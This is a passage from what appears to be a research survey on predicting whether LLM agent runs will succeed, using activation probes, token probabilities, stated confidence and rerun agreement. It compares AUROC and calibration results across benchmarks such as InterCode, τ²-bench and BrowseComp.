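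A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then predicts the outcome label, and Platt scaling corrects the probabilities. Mammen and colleagues did not allow the Platt scaling to have a negative slope, so it could not reverse the ranking. They split the runs into five parts and, for each part, fitted every step from the rescaling to the Platt scaling on the other four.

### Why the test needs new tasks

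Attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) measured this in four collections of coding-agent runs using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all attempts at a task have the same outcome and about 0 if they are no more alike than attempts at different tasks. The correlation was at least 0.71 in every collection.

If an evaluator splits such runs at random, attempts at the same task end up in both the training and the test data. A probe could then learn to recognise each task and predict its usual outcome. It would score well on the test but have no basis for predicting the outcome of a new task. Putting all attempts at a task on the same side of the split prevents this.

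Testing a probe on new tasks does not prevent every shortcut, because the probe can still rank them by general signs of difficulty. Tasks from the same project may also resemble one another. The probes on SWE-bench runs could identify the repository almost perfectly, so an evaluator who wants to know how a probe will perform on unfamiliar code should hold out whole repositories. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues similarly held out whole phone apps.

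### Two probes on complete coding runs

Mammen and colleagues tested two methods on InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent has at most ten turns to run commands and read the results. It has three environments: Bash (200 usable tasks), SQL databases (1,014) and Python (971). The agents used three models: two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (14 and 7 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion).

The Action Representation Probe (ARP) averages the final-layer activations $\mathbf{h}_t$ at the last token of each action. If $A$ is the set of action steps,

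$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\mathbf{h}_t, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \text{PCA}_{64}\bigl(\text{standardize}(\bar{\mathbf{h}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u} + b)$$

and Platt scaling turns $\hat{y}$ into the confidence estimate. The average leaves out the final "submit" command, because the probe might otherwise learn from the wording of that command instead of the work before it.

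Averaging removes the order of the steps. Latent Trajectory Dynamics (LTD) instead measures how the activation moves between points in the run, such as from the end of the reasoning to the end of the action. For neighbouring states, it computes the change in direction and the relative distance:

$$d_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_t\cdot\mathbf{h}_{t+1}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_t\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{t+1}\rVert}, \qquad d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{t+1}-\mathbf{h}_t\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_t\rVert + \epsilon}$$

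where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Another feature, path efficiency, divides the distance between the first and last states by the total distance travelled:

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_T-\mathbf{h}_1\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\mathbf{h}_{t+1}-\mathbf{h}_t\rVert}$$

A path that goes three units in one direction and then four at a right angle is seven units long but ends five units from its start, so its efficiency is 5/7, or about 0.71. A path that returns to its start has an efficiency of 0. LTD summarizes such measurements in 28 features and gives them to a logistic regression.

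The table compares both methods by AUROC with HTC, which uses 48 features of the token-probability trace, and with a recalibrated average token probability.

| Model and environment | Success rate | Token probability | HTC | LTD | ARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen-14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen-14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
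| Qwen-7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen-7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Mammen and colleagues conclude that their methods, LTD and ARP, consistently outperform the others. One of the two had the highest AUROC and the lowest Brier score in each of the nine combinations, but a user would have to choose between them in advance. LTD ranked runs worse than HTC in four combinations, and ARP did so in one, DeepSeek on Bash. ARP's loss may be due to chance, since with about 45 successes in 200 runs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Its lead on SQL and Python is less likely to be due to chance because those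 environments have about five times as many runs.

ARP also had a better Brier score than a constant estimate at the base rate in every combination, by 0.007 to 0.069. A probe had the lowest ECE in only three combinations. For DeepSeek on Python, the recalibrated token probability had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.520, so it was hardly more informative than a constant estimate.

Mammen and colleagues ran each task only once, with the model always choosing its most likely token, so, as with HTC, there is no way to test whether the probe can tell successful runs from failed runs of the same task. Their comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only the task description. They suggest using the probe to catch failures before an action takes effect, but they tested it only on activations averaged over complete runs. An activation from a single early action could look quite different from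 that average.

### Predicting failure in the first rounds

*Doomed from the Start* tests probes on unfinished runs, using three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on TextCraft and WebShop. For each of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers collected 800 runs and trained a separate logistic regression on the activations from each of the first six rounds. Whenever they split the data, they kept all attempts at the same task together.

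The AUROCs above 0.8 after one round of TextCraft, mentioned earlier, came from probes on two of these models. On WebShop, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third, while for Llama-3.2-3B it stayed near chance for two rounds. A predictor that used only token probabilities, text lengths and the number of error messages was barely better than chance in the first round, and adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

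Unlike the comparison features, the activations can reflect what the task asks for, so the probe's early advantage could come from detecting difficult tasks. The researchers could have tested this by comparing attempts at the same task, since they made eight at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task, but they report only pooled AUROC. The rise on WebShop is better evidence that the activations contain information about the run, because the task description was available from the start. Even there, search results could show that a request is hard for any attempt.

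The researchers then used the probes to stop runs that were likely to fail. Their rule has a target recall, which is the share of runs that would succeed that it should allow to finish. The recall for the whole run depends on how much the checks overlap. If two checks each stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop 2% if they stop the same runs and 4% if they stop different ones. The method therefore chooses the thresholds for all the checks together. It tries many combinations on validation runs and picks the one that saves the most tokens while keeping the recall for the whole run at least two points above the target.

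Proving that the rule meets its target takes further successful runs. Even if the rule lets all $n$ of them finish, a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the true recall is only

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

Certifying a recall of 95% therefore takes at least 59 successful runs, and certifying 99% takes 299, however good the probe is.

With a target of 90%, the rule saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. In a further test on ALFWorld with a target of 95%, it saved 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, which had too few successes to justify stopping many runs. These savings have to repay the cost of building the probe. If $C_{\text{data}}$ is that cost, $\bar{C}$ the average cost of a run, $s$ the share saved and $C_{\text{mon}}$ the cost of monitoring a run, the number of runs needed to break even is

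$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\bar{C} - C_{\text{mon}}}$$

If the 800 training runs were the only overhead, a saving of 60% per run would offset them after about 1,330 further runs, and a saving of 10% would do so after 8,000. Monitoring may add overhead too. The researchers note that a common serving program can export activations but writes them to shared storage, and they did not measure the delay this causes.

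### Reading activations before the model writes

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict success on single answers using only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written a token. These activations are the same for every attempt at a question, so the probes can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same question, and within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

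Pooled AUROC nevertheless ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 on maths problems and from 0.67 to 0.91 on programming problems. The first-round figures from TextCraft are therefore no higher than what probes have achieved elsewhere from the question alone, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The probes usually beat predictors that used the question's words or its length. However, the words alone scored 0.83 against the probe's 0.81 for one DeepSeek model on programming, and question length scored 0.73 against the probe's 0.68 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths.

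Difficulty for people only partly matches difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition maths problems whose difficulty was known from students' results. Probes predicted this human difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the probe's estimates still predicted failure better than the human difficulty ratings did.

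Longer reasoning made success harder to predict in advance. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, which suggests that the activations still contained some information that a linear probe couldn't use. But the same type of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. Another possible explanation is that the outcome of longer reasoning depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which activations from before it starts can't contain.

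Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to choose among five model configurations for each maths problem, and matched the accuracy of the best single configuration at about 70% lower cost.

### Single tool calls and failed actions

Other probes estimate whether a single action is right or has worked. *MICE for CATs* (2025) estimates confidence in a tool call from the text that the model would produce if it stopped at each intermediate layer. It gets this text with the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into token probabilities using the step that the model normally applies only after its last layer. It then trains a classifier on how similar each layer's text is to the final tool call.

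With Llama 3 models on simulated tool calls, MICE matched or beat the baselines on a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins. It also led to better decisions about whether to make a call when correct calls were rewarded and wrong ones carried a risk. It worked on tools absent from its training data, too. These results are for individual calls, not whole runs.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues studied actions that fail without an error message. They tested decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed list in a single pass through the network. The model's input contains the agent's record of its actions and the current observation. If a tap on a phone screen misses, the record may still list turning on the Wi-Fi as done while the screen shows it off.

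The researchers built 6,175 test states from phone screens, ALFWorld and WebShop. Some differed only in whether the observation showed that the action had worked. When a failed action was recorded as successful, the models declared the task complete, moved on or bought the product in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and domain.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether the last action had worked. The table gives AUROC ranges for three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The model's own score is the probability it assigned to declaring success. The text-only classifier used the words in the input, or, for phones, only the words on the screen, without the model.

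| Domain | Own score, all states | Text-only, all states | Probe, all states | Own score, record claims success | Probe, record claims success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.63–0.69 | 0.59 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.55–0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because a simple word count can detect both kinds of failure. A failed action in ALFWorld produces the message "Nothing happens", and the WebShop page shows the option as unselected. The phone results are stronger evidence, since the probe did much better than a classifier that sees only the screen's words. But that classifier's score of 0.59 is easy to beat, because it cannot compare the screen with the goal.

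Task difficulty can't explain these results, because each decision point appears in the test data with the same mix of successful and failed versions. A probe that only recognised the task would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. The activations contained information about the particular attempt, but only about whether its last action had worked.

A monitor based on the probe overruled the model whenever it was about to declare success after an action that had probably failed. The researchers tested this with live agents and made 30% of the relevant actions fail silently. On WebShop, task success rose from 8.5% to 13.5%, while random overruling at about the same rate lowered it to 4.5%. On ALFWorld, success rose from 42.5% to 61.2%, but random overruling reached 58.2%, and the difference could be due to chance. Retrying was usually right on ALFWorld because about 80% of the actions the monitor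 checked had failed.

### Decodable information the model does not use

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that a trained classifier can extract information from the model's activations that its output doesn't reveal. They describe this as evidence that the model knows more than it outputs, but the results don't establish whether the model uses the information.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for whether the record contains a claim of success and one for whether the screen confirms it. If the model's decision depends only on the first, a probe can still read the second perfectly, even though changing that number would not affect the decision. In general, if the probe's score is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ and the model's decision depends on $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, then moving $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{w}$ changes the decision only if $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}$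 is not zero. Training a probe finds $\mathbf{w}$ but gives no information about $\mathbf{v}$.

On WebShop, the probe detected failed selections perfectly for decider-4b, a 4-billion-parameter model. But when the record listed the selection as successful, switching the page from a failed selection to a successful one changed the model's log-probability of buying by 0.00.

Finding out what information a model uses requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, replace the activation at one layer with the activation from a paired input, and measure how much of the difference between the two outputs this restores. On phone tasks, patching layer 24 of decider-4b's 32 layers restored 60% of the effect of the screen observation but only 25% of the effect of the claimed success. Patching layer 30 restored 62% of the latter. Information about the screen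 had thus reached the point of decision by the middle layers, while the claimed success had a strong influence only near the end.

A probe may predict a run's failure from the repository's identity or the length of the run so far, so its success does not show that the agent has recognised the failure. The agent's stated confidence may also be poor even when a probe predicts well, because the model may not use the same information when it writes a number.

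### Why probes did so poorly on SWE-bench

When comparing attempts at the same SWE-bench task, the probes described earlier were close to chance at predicting success during the first ten turns. The runs came from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which reports that linear probes could decode properties of the program being edited and predict an edit's outcome up to 25 steps ahead. So the activations contained plenty of information about the work, but predicting an edit's outcome is different from predicting whether the agent will solve the issue.

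Difficulty cues explain part of the contrast with the higher AUROCs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* found that the Laguna probe's pooled AUROC was 0.107 above its within-task AUROC, with a 90% interval from 0.046 to 0.165. The pooled figure is still only about 0.62, far below the 0.86 on TextCraft, so the choice of measure cannot account for the whole contrast. Difficulty may be easier to recognise in a crafting game, where a long recipe means more steps, than in a software bug report.

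The successful probes were also mostly on weaker models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model may misunderstand the task or break the required format in its first message, and its activations could reflect either mistake immediately. Stronger models may fail because of a subtle error much later. This fits the earlier finding that failures become harder to predict as models improve, but no experiment has varied model strength while keeping everything else the same.

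When tasks are short, less of the run remains after the estimate. More than a third of the runs in *Doomed from the Start* ended within two rounds, so a probe applied after the first round could often draw on half of the run. Mammen and colleagues' probe covered all the actions in a run, including those that produced the final answer. Their runs lasted at most ten turns, which may be only a small part of a coding run.

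On SWE-bench too, activations from later in a run may be more informative. Text and length features did better on complete Laguna runs than on the first turns, but the researchers did not test activations beyond the tenth turn. The probes for failed actions had an even easier task, because the action's result was already in the model's input.

The repeated attempts from *Doomed from the Start* could be used to tell some of these explanations apart without new runs. If the probes' AUROC within each TextCraft task were close to 0.5, difficulty cues would explain most of the early signal there. If it stayed near 0.8, the difference from SWE-bench would have to come from the models, the length of the tasks or the kind of failure.

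## The signals compared on the same runs

A signal with an AUROC of 0.70 in one study isn't necessarily better than one with 0.65 in another, because the tasks, models and success rates differ. Comparing signals on the same runs is more informative.

### What each signal requires

The choice is often limited by what the user can access and when the decision has to be made.

| Signal | Access | Labelled runs | Extra computation | Earliest moment | Can it separate attempts at the same task? |
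|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities, fixed formula | Token probabilities | None for ranking | None | After the first action | In principle, but not measured for agents |
| Trained calibrator (HTC) | Token probabilities | Hundreds | Almost none | After the run | In principle, but not measured |
| Stated confidence before the run | Text | None for ranking | One request or more | Before the first action | No |
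| Stated confidence during or after the run | Text | None for ranking | One request per estimate | After the first action | Weakly, in one small study |
| Vote share across reruns | Text and a resettable environment | None for ranking | Several complete runs | After the reruns | No |
| Similarity of one run to the others | Text and a resettable environment | None for ranking | Several complete runs | After the reruns | In principle, but the order can reverse on hard tasks |
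| Probe on the prompt | Activations | Hundreds | Almost none | Before the first token | No |
| Probe on the run | Activations | Hundreds | Almost none | After the first action | Near chance in the first ten turns on SWE-bench |
| Number of turns (baseline) | Text | None for ranking | None | After the run | In principle, since attempts differ in length |

Signals that can rank runs without labels still need labels for recalibration. Estimates made before a run can't distinguish between attempts at the same task, because every attempt starts from the same information. Hathidara ran the small study of stated confidence.

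### Three families on 20 combinations

Bouchard and Chauhan compared token probabilities, self-assessment and rerun agreement for five models on four sets of tasks, three from $\tau^2$-bench and one from BFCL-v4. This gave 20 combinations of model and task set. For each model and task, they computed all the scores for the same temperature-0 run.

Bouchard and Chauhan had to adapt methods designed for single answers to rate whole runs. For token probabilities, they scored each action separately, then used the first, last, lowest or average score. For self-assessment, the model read the domain's rules, the tool descriptions and the run up to its last action, then judged whether the run had succeeded. They ended the transcript there so that a later confirmation from the customer couldn't reveal the outcome. For agreement between reruns, they compared actions and outcomes as well as closing messages.

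The last column of the table takes the best score in each family for each combination and averages the results.

| Family | Scores tested | Extra computation | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | None | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | One call | 0.691 |
| Agreement in actions | 4 | Three runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement in closing messages | 1 | Three runs | 0.603 |
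| Agreement in outcomes (trajectory equivalence) | 1 | Three runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

This favours families with many scores, because the best of twelve noisy results is partly luck. With sampling errors as large as the study's, the best of twelve independent scores with no predictive value would average an AUROC of about 0.6. The twelve token scores overlap heavily, so luck would add less for them, but it could still explain much of the gap between their best AUROC, 0.628, and the 0.5 expected by chance.

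The best single token score across all 15 $\tau^2$-bench combinations is the probability of the last action's text, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Choosing the best token score separately for each combination raises the average to 0.62, but a user has to choose before knowing the outcomes. The self-assessment score P(True) averages 0.59 without any such choice, and trajectory equivalence averages 0.68.

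Almost all of trajectory equivalence's lead over P(True) comes from the airline tasks, where trajectory equivalence averages 0.69 and P(True) averages 0.44. On the retail and telecoms tasks, both average about 0.67, although P(True) needs one extra call and trajectory equivalence needs three extra runs. On BFCL-v4, P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 for every model, at least as high as most of the agreement results there.

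Even on the airline tasks, most of the differences could be due to chance. For each model, Bouchard and Chauhan took the best agreement score and the best self-assessment score, then resampled the tasks to get an interval for the difference between them.

| Model | Agreement minus self-assessment, AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.34) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
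| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.40) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 (0.24 to 0.61) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.08 (−0.18 to 0.36) |

Only the interval for Qwen3.5-9B excludes zero. All five differences are also biased towards agreement, because its score was chosen from six options and the self-assessment score from two.

### How often counting turns did better

Bouchard and Chauhan also ranked the $\tau^2$-bench runs by their number of turns, with fewer turns counting as higher confidence. This ranking had an average AUROC of 0.66 over the 15 combinations. It did better than P(True) in nine combinations and better than the best of the twelve token scores in ten. Trajectory equivalence averaged only about 0.02 higher, which could be due to chance because each average has a standard error of nearly 0.02.

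The count isn't always reliable. For GPT-4o-mini on telecoms tasks, successful runs were longer on average than failed ones, and the AUROC was 0.40. Like the other signals here, the count may mostly measure how difficult the task is.

How well token scores ranked runs depended on both the formula and the tasks, and some scores tended to be higher for failed runs than for successful ones. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, the average of the actions' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.73, while the first action's probability had 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest length-normalized score of any action had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecoms tasks. Of the 240 AUROCs for token scores, 91 were below 0.5, and 21 had intervals entirely below it. About six would be expected to have such intervals if none of the scores had predictive value, so at least some of these reversals are probably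 real.

### Self-assessments that were too low

Most of the evidence on stated confidence in coding tasks shows overconfidence, but some of Bouchard and Chauhan's results show underconfidence. MiniMax-M3 succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, and its P(True) scores had an ECE of 0.56. If it had given every run a score of 100%, its scores would have been only 26 points too high on average, so at least 30 of the 56 points must come from scores that were too low. The same reasoning applies to Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, where it had a success rate of 80% and an ECE of 0.43.

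One reason may be the prompt, which defines success as accomplishing the user's goals correctly and completely, and lists several kinds of failure, such as skipped confirmations. A run that rightly refuses a customer's request could look like a failure under that definition. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test this explanation. They also did not recalibrate the scores, so the ECE values measure how well calibrated the raw scores are, not how well calibrated they could be after recalibration.

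### Token probabilities and stated confidence in a second test

Oh and colleagues discuss the same three families, but tested only token-based scores and stated confidence on $\tau^2$-bench. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 each attempted the 114 retail and 114 telecoms tasks once. After each turn, the agent gave the probability that its current response or action was correct, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the run. They therefore tested whether average confidence in single steps predicts the outcome, not whether an agent can estimate its chance of finishing the task.

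| Model and domain | Success rate | Token probabilities (NLL), AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecoms | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecoms | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.580 |

NLL and stated confidence each had the higher AUROC in two of the four rows. Oh and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these AUROCs, but with 114 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 0.05. In the last row it is about 0.15, because Kimi-K2.5 failed only four tasks. The rank correlation with success was significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecoms tasks, where it was 0.21 for NLL and 0.33 for stated confidence. Even there, the difference between the two AUROCs is too small to establish which signal is better.

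Oh and colleagues conclude that existing estimators are often close to random on these tasks, but their finding covers the averages they tested, not a question about the whole run. Bouchard and Chauhan found such a question more useful on the telecoms tasks, where P(True) scored between 0.61 and 0.85. The two studies also used different models, so the wording of the question may not be the only cause of the difference.

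### Why the rankings differ

The two studies got different results from nearly the same formula on the same benchmark. Oh and colleagues averaged token log-probabilities over all actions and got AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.65 on the telecoms tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan used a nearly identical average and got AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.53. For GPT-4o-mini the AUROC was 0.37 ± 0.10, meaning that more confident runs failed more often, while GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The studies used different agent models and different simulated customers, which were Kimi-K2.5 in one study and GPT-4.1-mini in the other. No experiment has varied the agent and the simulated customer separately.

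The kind of task also matters. On the three question benchmarks reported earlier for HTC, the last step contains the graded answer, and its average token probability had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. On $\tau^2$-bench, success depends mainly on the state of a database or device, which the agent's final message may not reflect.

The effect of model size is harder to assess, because the studies don't compare sizes within one model family. Success rate alone can't explain the differences. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of the airline tasks, but P(True) had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

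Studies also score different parts of the run. Mammen and colleagues left the final submit command out of their token average because it contains none of the solution. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the actions, and had agents write each one as plain text so that its token probabilities were visible for every model. Many deployed agents use a provider's built-in tool calling, which may not return those probabilities. When Bouchard and Chauhan repeated one retail experiment with built-in calls, they could not compute the token scores. Trajectory equivalence hardly changed (0.759 and 0.761), while agreement between closing messages fell from 0.762 to 0.716.

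Recalibration can change which signal looks best on ECE or the Brier score, so a fair comparison recalibrates either every signal in the same way or none of them. It can also hide that a signal ranks runs well in one domain and badly in another. On telecoms tasks, where high token confidence predicts failure, a logistic regression fitted to labelled runs can learn a negative slope and so reverse the ranking. The AUROC then rises from 0.24 to 0.76 on similar runs, but the same regression would also reverse a good ranking on retail tasks.

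A shared collection of runs would remove several of these differences, but in their survey Lin and colleagues found no collection that covers several domains and uses a common protocol for comparing estimators.

### Does combining signals help?

Two signals can be better together if they make different mistakes. Suppose the scores from each signal follow a bell curve among successful runs and another of the same width among failed runs. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are their AUROCs, $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(A_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the signals among runs with the same outcome, the best weighted sum has an AUROC of

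$$A_{\text{both}} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

Combining two signals with AUROCs of 0.70 gives an AUROC of 0.77 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.71 if their correlation is 0.8. Low correlation alone is not enough, since an uncorrelated signal with an AUROC of 0.50, such as random numbers, adds nothing.

For single answers, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one such hybrid, CoCoA, which combines the model's confidence in an answer with agreement across samples. The most direct test on agents is Mehta's, which used five runs on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. After every run, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A logistic regression combined these ratings with agreement across reruns to predict whether the majority answer was wrong, and it was trained and tested on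 separate questions.

| Model | Agreement, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC | Both, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.651 | 0.522 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5 | 0.734 | 0.547 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.739 | 0.481 | 0.701 |

Combining the signals did not help for any model. Mehta suggests that agreement already contains the predictive information in stated confidence. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence contained almost no predictive information. The two signals had a low correlation. If they had none, the formula would give GPT-5 a combined AUROC of 0.738, a gain of only 0.004. Fitting weights on a few dozen errors can easily lower the AUROC by more than that. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether combining two predictive signals helps.

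The table has no confidence intervals either. With roughly 20 to 25 wrong majority answers per model, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07. By that rough estimate, Llama is the only model for which agreement's advantage over stated confidence is clearly larger than sampling noise.

Combining signals, as described earlier, has also helped little. Adding token and text features to the early-stopping probe did not improve it, and combining stated estimates from before and after the run gave mixed results.

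Bouchard and Chauhan did not test combined predictors, but their results suggest that P(True) and trajectory equivalence are a better pair to combine. For GPT-4o-mini on telecoms tasks, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.85 and trajectory equivalence 0.34. For Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, P(True) had 0.36 and trajectory equivalence 0.87. A plain average could hurt in both cases, because one of the signals tends to score failed runs above successful ones. A weighted average would need weights learned from labelled runs of the same model and domain, but the telecoms runs included only 12 successes and the airline runs only 13 failures.

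## Confidence early in a run and on longer runs

To stop failing runs early, a user needs a signal with good discrimination, meaning that it separates failing runs from successful ones well before the end. Calibration concerns whether an estimate of 80% is as reliable at step 40 as at step 4, or on a long task as on a short one.

### Deep-research runs from start to finish

*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) tracked several signals throughout runs of deep-research agents. It used 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 text-only questions from HLE. Runs averaged 31.6, 20.7 and 13.5 steps, respectively. Five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters attempted every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per run.

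At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Last-step perplexity averaged 0.67. The best token measure, the highest token entropy anywhere in the run, averaged 0.70, but the researchers chose how to aggregate each measure after seeing the results.

The paper also measures agreement among the eight runs for two of the models. Semantic entropy based on answer counts had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for stated confidence on the same six combinations. Like vote share, semantic entropy can only separate easy questions from hard ones, so much of the 0.85 for final stated confidence might also come from differences in difficulty. Eight runs per question would have been enough to calculate a within-task AUROC, but the paper reports only pooled figures.

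Halfway through the run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest value raised the halfway average AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with four token measures did no better than stated confidence alone at any point.

Out of 100 runs, about 62 would fail. Based on the paper's average precision and recall, a monitor that stopped every run with a stated confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point would stop 38 of these, but also about 18 of the 38 runs that would have succeeded. At the end, the same threshold would flag 30 runs, all but one or two of them failures.

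### Path switching

The researchers attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons its search direction and tries another. Its confidence in the old direction then has little to do with whether the run succeeds. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with Nobel-winning pupils, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70% to 55%. It found the right man at the next step, so a monitor that stopped the run at its lowest confidence would have stopped it just before it found the answer.

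The researchers counted switches by searching the runs for phrases that signal a new approach. In a check against human annotations, almost all the detected switches were real, but the method missed about a quarter of the real ones. It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of HLE runs.

The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the correlation also rose among questions of similar difficulty.

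| Correct runs out of eight | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| 3–5 | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| 6–8 | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Successful runs also ended with confidence 15 points above their average for the first 70% of the run, while failed runs ended 6 points below theirs.

Path switching plausibly explains part of this pattern, but these results don't isolate its effect. Five steps after its last switch, an agent is also closer to its answer and has read more evidence, which could improve its estimates even without a switch. The comparison between benchmarks only partly supports the explanation. On Terminal-Bench, where mid-run confidence was more informative, 50% of runs contained a switch, a smaller share than on BrowseComp. The share was smaller still on HLE, yet GLM-4.7's mid-run AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62 across the three research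 benchmarks.

The researchers suggest that coding commands make lasting changes, so early actions constrain later ones. Task difficulty could also account for some of the difference. For one Qwen model on Terminal-Bench, AUROC rose only from 0.76 at 20% of the run to 0.78 at 70%, as one would expect if confidence mainly reflected task difficulty.

No signal can make early prediction perfect, because a run's outcome may still be undecided. Suppose half of the runs at some step have a 70% chance of success and the other half 30%. Even an assessor who knew each run's chance exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.70. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimated such chances by restarting coding agents from intermediate states of failed SWE-bench Verified runs. They found that model judges' labels for the first mistake were a poor substitute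 for these estimates. Judges from different model families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases.

### What the halfway estimates measured

In its main experiments, *Last Step Matters* prompted agents to estimate, with each tool call, how likely the call was to return relevant information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent can be 90% sure that a page will be useful without expecting to answer the question.

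Two other prompts, tested on one model and two benchmarks, asked for the probability that continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer. The pattern was the same with both, so the wording doesn't fully explain it. But even a perfect answer to these prompts would leave out the chance of succeeding by another path, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent could predict success mid-run if asked for the overall probability. The token measures don't depend on a question, and they were no better.

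The wording also complicates the calibration figures. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded, and the ECE was 0.46. At the end, mean confidence was 65% and the ECE was 0.34. The halfway ECE is a poor measure of overconfidence because it compares confidence in a search with the success of a run. The final ECE is more meaningful because the agent has an answer to assess by then. It equals the difference between mean confidence and the success rate, so confidence was too high on average in every bin. Recalibration could remove much of that error.

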